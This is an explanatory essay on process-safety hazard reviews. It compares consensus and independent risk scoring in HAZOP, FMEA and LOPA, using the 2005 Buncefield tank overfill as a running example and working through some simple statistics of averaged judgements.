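# Group versus independent judgement in hazard reviews and risk scoring

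## What a hazard review asks people to judge

A hazard review is an organised attempt to list the ways a plant, procedure or product could cause harm, and to judge how serious each one is. Chemical works, hospitals and armed forces run them. Records and calculations help, but much of a review is the opinion of a handful of people who know the system. They can form that opinion together in a meeting, separately, or by a mixture of the two. Which works best may well depend on what they are judging.

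On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot, north-west of London. *Buncefield*, the account of the accident by the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), gives the sequence of events. The level gauge stuck at 03:05, so the three alarms that relied on its reading stayed silent. A backup switch should have shut the pipeline valves automatically, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Petrol began spilling from the roof vents at 05:37. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:00, by which time over 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The fire lasted five days. The accident injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. *Gasoline Storage Tank Overfilled* (Marsh, 2026) puts the cost at £894 million.

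### The three questions

A review of that tank in, say, November 2005 would have had to answer the three questions that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put at the bottom of all risk analysis: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Their answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

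R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

A *hazard* is a source of danger, here the petrol. A *hazard scenario* is one described chain from a cause to a harmful consequence: the gauge sticks, the switch fails, the tank overflows, the cloud finds a spark, and the blast hurts people nearby. *Severity* is how much harm the scenario does. *Frequency* is how often people expect it to happen, usually per year. *Risk* covers both severity and frequency, and Kaplan and Garrick object to the habit of multiplying them into one figure. An accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years and one that kills one person once in 100 years both come to 0.01 deaths a year, but few people would consider them equivalent.

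A scenario description must specify the outcome before reviewers can score it. "Tank 912 overflows" is not enough, because an overflow can end in a puddle, a fire or an explosion. Haugen and Rausand, in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, distinguish the worst case that is physically possible from the worst case that people find believable. If one reviewer scores the worst possible case and another scores the worst believable one, their severity scores will differ even if they agree about everything else. The frequency score must also refer to the same outcome as the severity score, since tanks overflow more often than they explode.

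Both answers about Tank 912 would probably have been wrong, for different reasons. On severity, *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) reports that people expected an overfill to cause a fire inside the bund, the walled area around the tank that catches spills. Marsh and the regulators instead describe an explosion, and the COMAH Competent Authority accepts that it was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have anticipated. More discussion on site would probably not have improved the severity answer.

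Frequency was another matter. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called in the contractor, and they did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often it was happening. So the knowledge existed on the site, in the heads of people who dealt with the gauge, and a review could have collected it. (Nobody had in fact done a risk assessment of the control room's operations.)

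In an example from Kaplan and Garrick, somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox in Los Angeles. The man would say that reaching inside is not risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would say it is. Two reviewers who disagree about a frequency may also know different things, in which case one of them has something to tell the other. Or they may just be guessing differently, and the scores alone do not show which is the case.

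### The risk matrix

In most reviews, people choose a band for severity and a band for frequency rather than give exact numbers, and then look up the pair in a grid. ASEMS's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes grids with three to eight bands on each side. Where the bands have numbers, neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten.

The small matrix below works that way for frequency. Its severity levels are the four most severe from a five-level list by Haugen and Rausand. Each cell is the sum of its frequency and severity band numbers, a method that ASEMS illustrates with a shipping example.

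| Frequency of the scenario | 1: medical treatment | 2: permanent disability | 3: one death | 4: several deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4: once in 1 to 10 years | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3: once in 10 to 100 years | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2: once in 100 to 1,000 years | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1: once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A reviewer who expects a bund fire that kills one person about once in 500 years would score it 5. A colleague who expects the same fire once in 50 years would score it 6. The scores differ by only one point, but the colleague expects ten times as many fires, so an error of one band is a tenfold error.

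The bands also hide some disagreements and exaggerate others. "Once in 110 years" and "once in 900 years" fall in the same band, while "once in 90 years" and "once in 110 years" fall in different ones. ASEMS points out that if the severity bands also step by ten, the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100. Adding the band numbers treats one step of severity as equivalent to a tenfold change in frequency. That is roughly defensible for the step from one death to ten, but much harder to defend for the step from medical treatment to permanent disability. Whoever designs the grid makes that choice for everyone who later uses it.

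*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies of tank overfill that site operators had sent to the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. All used the same method, which estimates how often a fault starts a chain of events and multiplies that by the chance that each later condition or failed safeguard lets the chain continue. The estimated frequency of the harmful outcome, before any credit for safeguards such as alarms and valve trips, ranged from 0.0000002 to 0.038. The highest figure is about 180,000 times the lowest, a difference of more than five bands.

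Some of that spread surely comes from the analysts. Chambers and colleagues found that rigour and data quality varied widely, and that estimates of human error dominated a number of the frequencies in every study. But not all of the spread should be read as disagreement, because the sites and the liquids differed, the summary gives no unit for these figures, and the regulator does not endorse the data. No two of the studies scored the same tank, so we can't tell from the review how much of the spread is due to the analysts.

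### HAZOP and FMEA

A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, is one of two methods that come up constantly in this field. It mainly answers the first question, what can happen. Haugen and Rausand's *HAZOP* describes a team from several disciplines that meets repeatedly and goes through a design piece by piece, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and level. Combining "more" with "level", for example, gives an overfilled tank. The team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and records what somebody should do. The usual worksheet has a column for each of these but none for a severity or frequency score. ASEMS's *HAZOP* traces the method to the chemical company ICI in the early 1960s, which had found that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who was in the team. The guide words reduce that dependence,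 but ASEMS still lists the leader's skill and the team's knowledge among the things that determine whether a HAZOP succeeds.

In an FMEA, or failure mode and effects analysis, a team goes through the parts of a machine or the steps of a procedure and identifies how each can fail. The team scores each failure for severity, probability of occurrence and detectability (how likely somebody is to notice the failure), usually on ten-point scales, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the analyses of two hospital teams, which had each studied the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, with 22 incident reports from the same hospitals over three years. Nine of the incidents were of kinds that the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses.

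The scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected a repeat about once a year. This does not prove the teams wrong, since there were only 22 reports and hospital staff do not report everything. The omitted doses are harder to explain this way, and a team cannot score a failure that is not on its list.

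### Three ways to reach a score

Once a scenario is on the list, a team can settle its score in at least three ways:

- The group talks until it agrees on one score, a *consensus score*.
- Each person scores alone and somebody calculates a *pooled score*, for example the mean or the median.
- People score alone, discuss the differences, then score alone again. The second set of scores can then go into a pooled score.

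If five people chose a frequency band for Tank 912 from the matrix above, four might choose band 2. The fifth, a supervisor who had freed the sticking gauge by hand several times that autumn, might choose band 4. In an open discussion, the supervisor might persuade the others, or might hear three senior colleagues say "band 2" and not object. If nobody discusses the scores and the group's result is the median, that result is band 2, and the supervisor's knowledge of the gauge has no effect. The mean would be 2.4, which is hardly better. If the five compare their scores before discussing them, they see that one differs, the supervisor explains why, and the others can revise their scores in writing.

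That example favours the last procedure because the person who disagrees has relevant knowledge. If the person who chose band 4 were only confident and well-spoken, the discussion would spread a mistake that would not have affected the median.

### What "independent" can mean

People who recommend "independent" scoring or review can mean quite different things by it.

*Independent scoring* means each person records a score before seeing or hearing anyone else's. *Separate scoring* means people judge severity and frequency as two questions, perhaps with a fire specialist on severity and an instrument engineer on frequency. *Outside review* means the scorers do not answer to the organisation they are judging. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a depot's own staff can score independently, and a panel of outsiders can agree every score in a discussion where the most senior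 member speaks first.

The literature uses "independent" loosely. Haugen and Rausand want an "independent" HAZOP leader, meaning one with no responsibility for the process, which is unrelated to whether anybody scores alone. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that the systems for filling tanks at Buncefield were deficient even though auditors had "independently" checked them, which again refers to outside review. Engineers also call safeguards independent when they do not share a weak point. The three alarms on Tank 912 were not independent in that sense, because all of them relied on one gauge. Five reviewers who have just heard the chief engineer's estimate have a similar problem, and their five scores may contain little more information than his one.

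Independent scoring reduces some kinds of error more than others. *Noise* is unwanted scatter between scorers. For example, one scorer may estimate once in 50 years and another once in 500, though neither has a reason the other lacks. Averaging several independent scores partly cancels this out. *Bias* is error that the scorers share, and it survives averaging. Five people scoring the Buncefield tank separately in 2005 would quite possibly all have written "bund fire". ASEMS warns that a team that knows the risk matrix may also lean, knowingly or not, towards scores that fall in a lower cell and attract less attention from management. Outside reviewers have less reason to do this, but they would not necessarily have known better than the staff what a petrol cloud could do.

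Talk seems useful for listing scenarios, because one person's remark about a gauge can prompt someone else to ask about the switch behind it. When people estimate a number, talk can also reveal facts they need to choose a good one, and often those facts only come out in conversation. But once someone says a number aloud, the others can copy it without learning anything. So it isn't obvious whether a review should ban talk or rely on it. Whoever runs the review has to decide which parts gain from talk and which lose by it, and therefore what people should write down before the talking starts.

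## Dividing the work between the meeting and the analyst

In a long-standing chemical industry practice, a team meets to find the hazards, and one or two analysts afterwards estimate the size and frequency of the few that need it. Trevor Kletz, who had worked at ICI, set out this division in *Hazop & Hazan*, which Haugen and Rausand list as the first main textbook on HAZOP. Many teams nevertheless score risks in the meeting itself, for some good reasons.

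### Inside a HAZOP meeting

Before the meeting, the leader divides the plant into *nodes*, each usually a length of pipe or a vessel. Conditions such as pressure and temperature should stay roughly the same throughout a node, so that the team can discuss it as one thing. The team then takes each node through the same steps:

1. Somebody who knows the design states the *design intent*, which is what should happen at the node, with figures where possible.
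2. The leader combines a guide word with a quantity to give a *deviation*. "No" and "flow" give "no flow".
3. The team lists possible causes of the deviation.
4. The team works out the consequences, for production as well as for safety.
5. The team names the safeguards that already exist.
6. The team decides whether somebody should do something about the problem, and who.

The recorder fills in a row of the worksheet and the leader moves to the next guide word. When no useful combinations remain, somebody highlights the node on the drawing and the team goes on to the next one.

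Crawley's teaching notes for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, *Identification of Hazards*, apply this to a petrol station. The node is the hose, and its design intent is to move about 25 litres of petrol a minute into a customer's car. For "no flow" alone, the worksheet lists nine causes, from a failed pump to a blocked vent on the underground tank, and ten actions. Five go to the person who runs the forecourt, three to the designer and two to both. Most of the ten actions are checks or questions, such as whether the drains could cope with a spill.

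Crawley also scripts a short discussion of too much flow. The designer says the pump cannot exceed 25 litres a minute and the nozzle shuts by itself when the car's tank is full. A customer replies that people have overridden the nozzle before, and that it could fall out of the car. The forecourt attendant worries more about where the petrol would go, because at 25 litres a minute it might overload the drains and then catch fire. None of the three had described that whole scenario at the start. Crawley wrote the dialogue to teach how a meeting should go, so it isn't evidence that real meetings go that way.

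Nobody in the dialogue says how likely the fire is or how many people it would hurt. Crawley wants the team to record a concern and move on, because some of the data may not be in the room and solving problems takes time. He thinks only about 20% of the points a team raises need any action.

Meetings take up a lot of the team's time. Crawley allows two to three hours for each major piece of equipment and at most six hours of study a day, so a plant with 40 such pieces would occupy the whole team for 13 to 20 days. Others set tighter limits. Haugen and Rausand would end each session after two hours. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, recommend no more than half a day, because people get much less done in the afternoon after a morning of study.

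### Who attends

Haugen and Rausand describe a basic team of a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer. Operators, maintenance staff and suppliers join depending on the plant. In *Hazard & Operability Studies*, Lihou suggests about six people and never more than nine, always including someone with first-hand experience of running the plant or a very similar one. Primatech, a consultancy that sells HAZOP software, gives a range of three to eight.

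The leader's job is to get answers out of the team by preparing the nodes, asking the questions, drawing in quiet members and ending repetitive arguments. Lihou warns against leaders who try to catch up on a late schedule by listing causes and consequences themselves, because the team then stops contributing and just listens. But he wants the leader to study the drawings beforehand and keep private notes of possible problems, in case the team misses them. The leader therefore makes a list before hearing anyone else's ideas, and can compare it with the team's later. The other members could do the same, although Lihou does not suggest it.

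The recorder, or scribe, needs enough technical knowledge to follow the discussion but may say very little. Primatech wants scribes who can start typing as soon as a consensus emerges, so the worksheet shows what the team agreed. If one member had doubts and the rest talked him out of them, the row will probably look the same as one everybody accepted at once. An analyst who later uses the worksheet to estimate a frequency cannot tell the two apart.

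Primatech recognises that teams can agree too easily. It suggests that one member act as devil's advocate, and that the team include a senior engineer who has never worked with the process and can question what the others take for granted. Both suggestions seem sensible, though Primatech gives no evidence on how well either works.

### Does finding hazards need a meeting?

Lihou argues that people with different backgrounds are likely to find problems that one or two people would miss. Primatech makes the stronger claim that interaction produces a more complete review than the members would achieve by working separately, but neither source cites a test.

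Laboratory research on brainstorming gives some reason for doubt. In 1987 the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe published experiments that compared groups talking together with the same number of people working alone. They merged the solo lists and removed the duplicates, and the people working alone still produced more ideas. Much of the loss seemed to come from having to take turns, because people may forget or discard their ideas while they wait to speak. Output also fell when people sat in separate rooms but could speak only while the others were silent.

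Six people should find more hazards than one person, whether or not they talk to each other. The relevant comparison is between a six-person meeting and six separate lists that somebody then merges, and Lihou's argument does not include it.

A HAZOP differs from those experiments, though. The laboratory participants answered open questions that needed no specialist knowledge, and they aimed to produce as many ideas as possible. In Feltoe's (2013) definition, a HAZOP team applies guide words line by line. Its members know different parts of the answer, and one person's contribution can depend on another's. Crawley's forecourt attendant knew about the drains, the designer knew the flow rate, and the customer knew how people misuse the nozzle. If all three had worked alone, a merged list might have contained "nozzle falls out" and "drains overload" without anyone connecting them.

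Attempts to automate HAZOP offer a little evidence on how well the guide words work without a team. Pasman and Rogers review two decades of programs that work through deviations on a model of the plant. The developers of one program reported that only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios it generated were correct and useful, although other developers claim much better results. Kletz was impressed by a program from Purdue University, but he warned that a serious hazard may depend on conditions that do not appear on the drawings and that only somebody on the team knows about. This is a good argument for including an operator, but not necessarily in a discussion, since the operator could also report in writing that the night shift leaves a particular valve open.

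The case for meeting is stronger for some steps than for others. Tracing a consequence from the pump to the drains to the fire takes several kinds of knowledge, and talking is a quick way to combine them. Listing the causes of "no flow" looks much more like the laboratory task, and Primatech uses the word "brainstorms" for it. A leader could ask everyone to write down causes for two minutes before anybody speaks, then go round the table and discuss the results. That would keep the discussion and might recover some of the ideas that people lose while waiting to speak.

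We don't yet know whether writing first would help teams find more hazards in a real plant. A proper test would give the same plant to several teams, only some of which wrote first. Benchmark exercises in which teams analysed the same plant come close to this, but Pasman and Rogers report that nobody has organised one even to compare the automated systems with a conventional team.

### Hazop and Hazan

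Kletz uses "Hazan", short for hazard analysis, to mean estimating how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, then comparing the result with a target. A team carries out a Hazop, which he recommends for every new design unless it exactly copies a plant that has already proved satisfactory. One or two people carry out a Hazan, and only when simpler ways of deciding what to do have failed.

Simpler methods than detailed hazard analysis are usually enough. Sometimes there is a cheap and obvious way to remove the hazard, and sometimes experience or a code of practice already gives the answer. Kletz cites a Hazop that produced 326 recommendations, of which only seven justified a detailed hazard analysis. Some estimates take five minutes, while detailed studies can take many weeks.

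Kletz's reasons for quantifying only some hazards are practical. Engineers do not have the need, the data or the resources to put numbers on every problem in every plant. These are good reasons not to send most hazards to the analyst, but they do not imply that a group would estimate frequencies any worse than the analyst. Citing Kletz in favour of independent scoring could therefore be misleading.

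His arrangement also falls short of independent scoring, because one analyst produces only one estimate and nobody learns how much a second analyst's would have differed. Two analysts who share an office and a spreadsheet may not be much better. To measure how much analysts differ, which the tank studies of Chambers and colleagues could not show, a company would have to give the same scenario to at least two analysts and stop them comparing notes. That would be impractical for 326 recommendations but seems feasible for seven.

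Kletz says that Hazop and Hazan both assume people will operate and maintain the plant as the designers intended, and in particular that they will test protective systems regularly and repair them promptly. Otherwise, he says, the methods are a waste of time. An analyst working from the Buncefield drawings would have seen a backup switch that closed the pipeline valves, but not that the switch's padlock was missing.

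### The stages of a project

At ICI, Hazop and Hazan were part of a series of six hazard studies that followed a project from the first idea to the running plant. Crawley dates the series to about 1970 and describes two later additions, numbered 0 and 7.

| Study | When | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (added later) | Research | Look for a process that is safer or cleaner by nature |
| 1 | Exploratory phase | Identify the basic hazards and assess possible sites |
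| 2 | Flowsheet | Identify and assess the significant hazards, using Hazan |
| 3 | Detailed design | Carry out the Hazop |
| 4 | Construction | Check that the builders have implemented earlier decisions |
| 5 | Commissioning | Make a final inspection |
| 6 | After start-up | Audit safety and review modifications |
| 7 (added later) | End of life | Plan how to dismantle the plant safely |

Kletz's general rule is that the Hazop comes before the Hazan, but he allows the analyst to start early on an obvious major hazard, so Hazan can appear in study 2 and Hazop in study 3. A Hazop needs detailed drawings, and by the time those exist it is expensive to move a tank or change the process. The fire hazard at a petrol depot is obvious without guide words, so an analyst can start on it while the layout is still easy to change. The Hazop then looks for the less obvious problems, and a few of those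 go back to an analyst.

As a side effect, an estimate for the largest hazards may already exist when the team meets. A company that wanted an independent check would have to keep that estimate from the members until they had written down their own.

### A layer of protection analysis

Pasman and Rogers describe two ways to take HAZOP results further, a full quantified risk assessment and the much simpler *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). LOPA, which was used in the tank studies that Chambers and colleagues examined, multiplies the frequency of the event that starts a scenario by the chance that each safeguard fails.

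Suppose that the scenario is an overflow from a petrol tank, and that an overflow would lead to the harmful outcome every time. The level gauge sticks during filling 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A separate alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to stop the flow 1 time in 10. An automatic trip should shut the valves if the operator does nothing, but it fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of the outcome is:

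0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is once in 10,000 years. If the company's target for this outcome is 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years, the frequency is ten times too high. The company needs another safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 10, or a tenfold improvement somewhere in the existing chain.

All these figures are invented, but the kinds of evidence behind them would be similar in a real study:

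| Input | Value | What data can supply | What somebody has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauge sticks during filling | 0.1 a year | Fault logs from the site, published failure rates | Whether the log is complete, and whether the published gauges resemble this one |
| Operator does not stop the flow | 1 in 10 | Records of drills and past alarms, usually few | How a tired person would respond at 3 a.m. |
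| Automatic trip fails | 1 in 100 | Test records | Whether people really carry out the tests and leave the trip switched on |
| Target | 0.00001 a year | None | How severe the outcome is, and how much risk the company will accept |

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The Buncefield alarms relied on the gauge, so an analyst could give no credit for the operator's response to them. The frequency would then be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, and the gap would be a hundredfold. With the automatic trip out of action as well, the frequency would stay at 0.1 a year, and the gap would be 10,000-fold. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the skill lies in finding out which safeguards would work when needed.

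The first input could be just as wrong. The Buncefield gauge stuck 14 times, at a rate of about 50 a year, which is 500 times the 0.1 in the example. Not every one of those episodes would have led to an overflow. Still, an analyst who took 0.1 from a published table would have greatly underestimated how often the gauge stuck, and the supervisors could have quickly corrected the figure.

Severity can determine whether the tank meets its target, even though it is not a factor in the multiplication, because companies commonly set stricter targets for worse outcomes. Suppose this company accepts a frequency of 0.0001 a year for an accident that kills one person and 0.00001 for one that kills several. An analyst who expects a fire within the tank's walled area and one death finds that the tank meets its target exactly. A colleague who expects an explosion and several deaths finds that the frequency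 is ten times the target. They agree about the gauge, the operator and the trip, but disagree about whether the company has to buy another safeguard. If only one of them does the calculation, nobody will discover the disagreement.

### Scoring risk in the meeting

Many teams do the scoring themselves rather than leave it to an analyst. Primatech treats it as normal to base the need for a recommendation on the scenario's risk, determined with a risk matrix or a LOPA after allowing for existing safeguards. This makes sense because a team that doesn't know whether an overflow would happen every year or every million years will struggle to say whether another alarm is worth fitting. In an FMEA, where researchers have run trials of different scoring methods, the team assigns severity and occurrence scores from the beginning.

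The first edition of IEC 61882, the international standard on HAZOP, stated in 2001 that some users found it helpful to rank deviations by severity or with a risk matrix. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) removed that sentence from the second edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). The removal need not mean that the IEC turned against ranking in the meeting. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) points out that teams rank whole hazard scenarios, not deviations, so the sentence was wrong and removing it changes nothing in practice.

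Another edit, however, seems to bring risk analysis into the HAZOP. The recorder's task changed from noting hazards for further evaluation and resolution in the 2001 edition to noting relevant data "for risk analysis, evaluation and treatment" in the 2016 edition. Primatech takes this to mean that the IEC now regards risk analysis as part of a HAZOP. That reading is possible, but the recorder could also collect data in the meeting for someone else to analyse later. The introduction to the 2016 edition still describes HAZOP as a tool for identifying risks.

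Crawley opposes scoring in the meeting. His worksheet has a column for the magnitude and frequency of each risk, but he wants people to fill it in afterwards. Scoring during the study, he says, takes a great deal of time, slows the study's momentum, and may start arguments. His point about time is easy to believe, since discussing each of the 326 recommendations in Kletz's example for five minutes would take the whole team 27 hours, or four and a half days at Crawley's limit of six hours a day. His worry about arguments is less convincing. The middle of a HAZOP is a bad time to discover that two engineers disagree about how often a pump fails, but the company would probably want to know why they disagree.

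Crawley's own practice is more mixed than that advice suggests. He also describes HAZID, a related study in which the team starts from a possible major accident and works out which defences would have to fail. In his view, HAZOP is good at finding problems that occur once in 10 to 100 years but tends to miss major hazards rarer than once in 1,000 years, which HAZID is meant to catch. His example of a HAZID worksheet, on the brakes of a car, includes ratings such as "high" and "low" for consequence and frequency. So the scenarios that get a rating on the team's worksheet are the rare, severe ones, with which the team has the least experience.

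Lihou's advice is also mixed. He recommends that one person investigate reliability calculations and long technical disputes outside the meeting. But he also suggests that the leader might draw in a shy member by asking him what severity he would give a consequence. This may well help the member join in, but the rest of the team then hears his score before giving their own. If the leader asked everybody to write down a score first, the shy member would contribute just as much.

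Paul Baybutt of Primatech has published a long critique of HAZOP. Primatech's list of the weaknesses he covers includes the difficulty of identifying important deviations, the treatment of several failures at once, the limitations of guide words and a lack of guidance on how to find causes. These are all problems with finding scenarios, so they count only indirectly against scoring in the meeting. If teams already miss scenarios, they could use the hours they spend choosing between band 2 and band 3 to look for more. Pasman and Rogers, who cite the critique, conclude that even a laborious HAZOP leaves some doubt about whether the team has found everything important.

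However, moving the scoring out of the meeting has a serious drawback, because the people who know the equipment best have gone back to their jobs. Crawley would usually have the leader and the secretary do the scoring. Lihou, like Haugen and Rausand, wants a leader with some distance from the project, which helps in chairing a discussion fairly but not in estimating how often a particular gauge sticks. The secretary may know little more than the leader.

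A team could avoid much of this by collecting evidence in the meeting and scoring it separately. In the meeting, the leader asks what people know that bears on the frequency, and the recorder writes it down, for example "gauge sticks often, not always logged", but nobody mentions a frequency band. The supervisor's knowledge then reaches whoever does the scoring, whether one analyst or every member of the team working alone.

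## Collecting independent scores

Suppose a meeting has collected what people know about Tank 912, including that its gauge sticks. Five of the attendees then separately write down how often an overflow would end in an explosion, before hearing anyone else's figure. The average of several scores is usually closer to the truth than a single score. The differences are also useful, since they show where one person knows something the others don't, or has misread the question.

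### Why an average is more accurate

A well-known argument for judging independently is *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy expert Olivier Sibony and the Harvard professor Cass Sunstein. Kahneman explained its basic equation to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error is the difference between a score and the truth. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which is roughly how far a typical error lies from that average. Both add to the total error, so a company that can't reduce its bias can still become more accurate by reducing its noise.

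It helps to measure errors in frequency estimates on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means a tenfold error, or one band in the matrix. Someone who estimates once in 50 years when the true frequency is once in 500 has an error of +1.

Let *s* be the standard deviation of one scorer's errors, *n* the number of scorers, and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If *r* is 0, knowing that one scorer is too high tells you nothing about the others. If *r* is 1, they all go wrong together. The sum of the scores has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of *ns*² from the individual scorers plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

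variance of the mean = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The table uses five scorers, each of whom would typically be out by a factor of ten (*s* = 1).

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean | Standard deviation of the mean | As a factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | about 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.92 | about 8 |

Averaging five people's scores cuts a tenfold error to about a threefold one if their errors are unrelated, but is barely better than using one person's score if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding more scorers wouldn't help much, because the standard deviation of the average can't fall below *s*√*r*, where *s* is the standard deviation for one scorer and *r* is the correlation. If *r* is 0.5, the minimum is 0.71*s*, and five scorers already bring it down to 0.77*s*.

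Averaging does not reduce a bias that the scorers share. If all five also tend to score ten times too low, the mean squared error on a log10 scale is 1 + 1 = 2 for one scorer and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for the average of five uncorrelated scorers. The square roots are 1.41 and 1.10, so the average is better but still typically wrong by more than a factor of ten.

### Shared evidence

People's errors can be correlated even if they have never spoken to each other, because they may have learned from the same sources. If five analysts had each taken the Buncefield gauge's failure rate from the published table in the LOPA example, all five estimates would have been too low by the same factor of 500. Their agreement would also have made the figure look more reliable than it was.

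For a single tank, an error like that looks exactly like bias. Reviewers can only tell the two apart over many scenarios, because a biased group errs in the same direction every time, while a poor table might give values that are too low for gauges and too high for pumps.

Scorers should usually get the same evidence, even though this makes their errors more correlated. Suppose that a common set of documents halves the standard deviation of each person's error, from 1 to 0.5, and raises the correlation between errors from 0 to 0.8. The average of five scores then has a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.45 before, so the group is almost as accurate and each individual is twice as accurate. In practice the group would probably gain, since the correlation between colleagues' errors is unlikely to be 0 to begin with. A better way to limit the correlation is to choose people with different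 experience, for example a supervisor from the site and an instrument engineer from another one.

### Scoring severity and frequency apart

A reviewer who has just pictured several dead colleagues may find the accident easier to imagine, and so score its frequency higher. The same alarm would then affect the risk score twice, through both severity and frequency.

On a logarithmic scale, the risk score is the sum of the severity and frequency scores, as in the matrix where the band numbers are added. Suppose that the error in each has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two errors are unrelated, the error in the sum is:

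√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

If they have a correlation of 0.6, it is:

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.89

The typical error in the risk has grown from a factor of five to a factor of eight, although neither score has become less accurate on its own. The 0.6 is invented, and finding the real figure would take an experiment, such as one in which some people score the frequency of a scenario without knowing how many people it would kill.

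Kahneman's general advice, in his interview with Nesterak, is to break a judgement into parts, judge each part independently and on facts as far as possible, and only then form an overall view. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, turns this advice into a procedure called the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which draws on research into hiring. A hazard review could follow the advice by having some people score severity and others score frequency. If there aren't enough people, everyone could score all the frequencies first and the severities on another day.

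When different people score severity and frequency, they may score different outcomes. For example, a fire specialist may score the severity of an explosion while the instrument engineer scores the frequency of any overflow. One person scoring both would be less likely to make this mistake, so separate scoring depends heavily on a precise description of the scenario.

### The scoring form

A workable procedure for Tank 912 might look like this:

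1. Give every scorer the same evidence pack, with the drawings, the gauge's fault log, the test records of the automatic trip and the supervisor's comment that the log is incomplete. Leave out any earlier estimate.
2. Describe the scenario precisely: "While Tank 912 is filling, petrol overflows and the vapour cloud explodes." A fire inside the bund is another scenario and gets its own form.
3. Use anchored scales, on which each band has a fixed meaning. "Once in 100 to 1,000 years" is anchored and "unlikely" is not.
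4. Ask for a range as well as a best estimate. A scorer might write "once in 300 years", and add that there is an 80% chance that the true figure lies between once in 50 and once in 3,000.
5. Ask for written reasons, such as "the gauge sticks about once a week, and I have never seen anyone test the trip".
6. Collect all the forms before anybody sees one.

Raters can disagree even when a scale has written definitions. In *Investigation of Human Subjectivity during Failure Mode Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, Banghart (2016) gave 15 FMEA practitioners from the aerospace industry a four-class severity scale with definitions adapted from a US military standard. They worked alone on failures in three aircraft systems. For the flight controls, they had only a short description, and 20 of their 36 ratings fell in the most severe class. For the hydraulic system, they also had failure and accident data,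 and their 39 ratings split almost evenly across the four classes (10, 9, 11 and 9).

Some of that scatter is legitimate, because the raters classified three different hydraulic failures, which needn't be equally severe. But if everyone had agreed, the ratings would have fallen into at most three classes. Based on the counts, at least nine of the 39 ratings differed from the most common rating for that failure. Banghart blames the data, but he paired each amount of information with a different aircraft system, so the hydraulic failures may have been harder to classify. The definitions were also open to interpretation. A failure belonged in the worst class if it "could result in death", and people can reasonably disagree about how unlikely a chain of events should count.

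In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony suggests using a relative scale because, he says, people agree more when they compare two cases than when they place one case on an absolute scale. A form could list a few familiar events whose frequency the site knows, and scorers could mark the new scenario as more or less common than each. This would probably work better for everyday failures than for explosions, because no site has a set of familiar explosions to compare against.

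The range helps to interpret a disagreement. If one scorer says once in 50 years and another says once in 500, and both give ranges from once in 10 to once in 5,000, they are probably both guessing. If the first gives a range from once in 30 to once in 80, he may know something the other doesn't. He may also be overconfident, as psychologists have found that people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. It's better to read the reasons before deciding.

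Collecting the forms together matters because the third person to open a shared spreadsheet sees two scores and can adjust his own without anyone noticing, so the scores are no longer independent. The arguments for this and for using ranges rest more on common sense than on evidence. The three radiotherapy FMEAs discussed next did not test either practice against an alternative.

### What the first scores reveal

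*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an FMEA of lung cancer radiotherapy at a British hospital. The team had two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers. One of the physicists, who acted as facilitator, drew up a list of 34 possible failures. The members individually scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, and could suggest additions to the list. They then met to discuss the additions and every failure for which members' scores on any of the three scales differed by more than 5 points.

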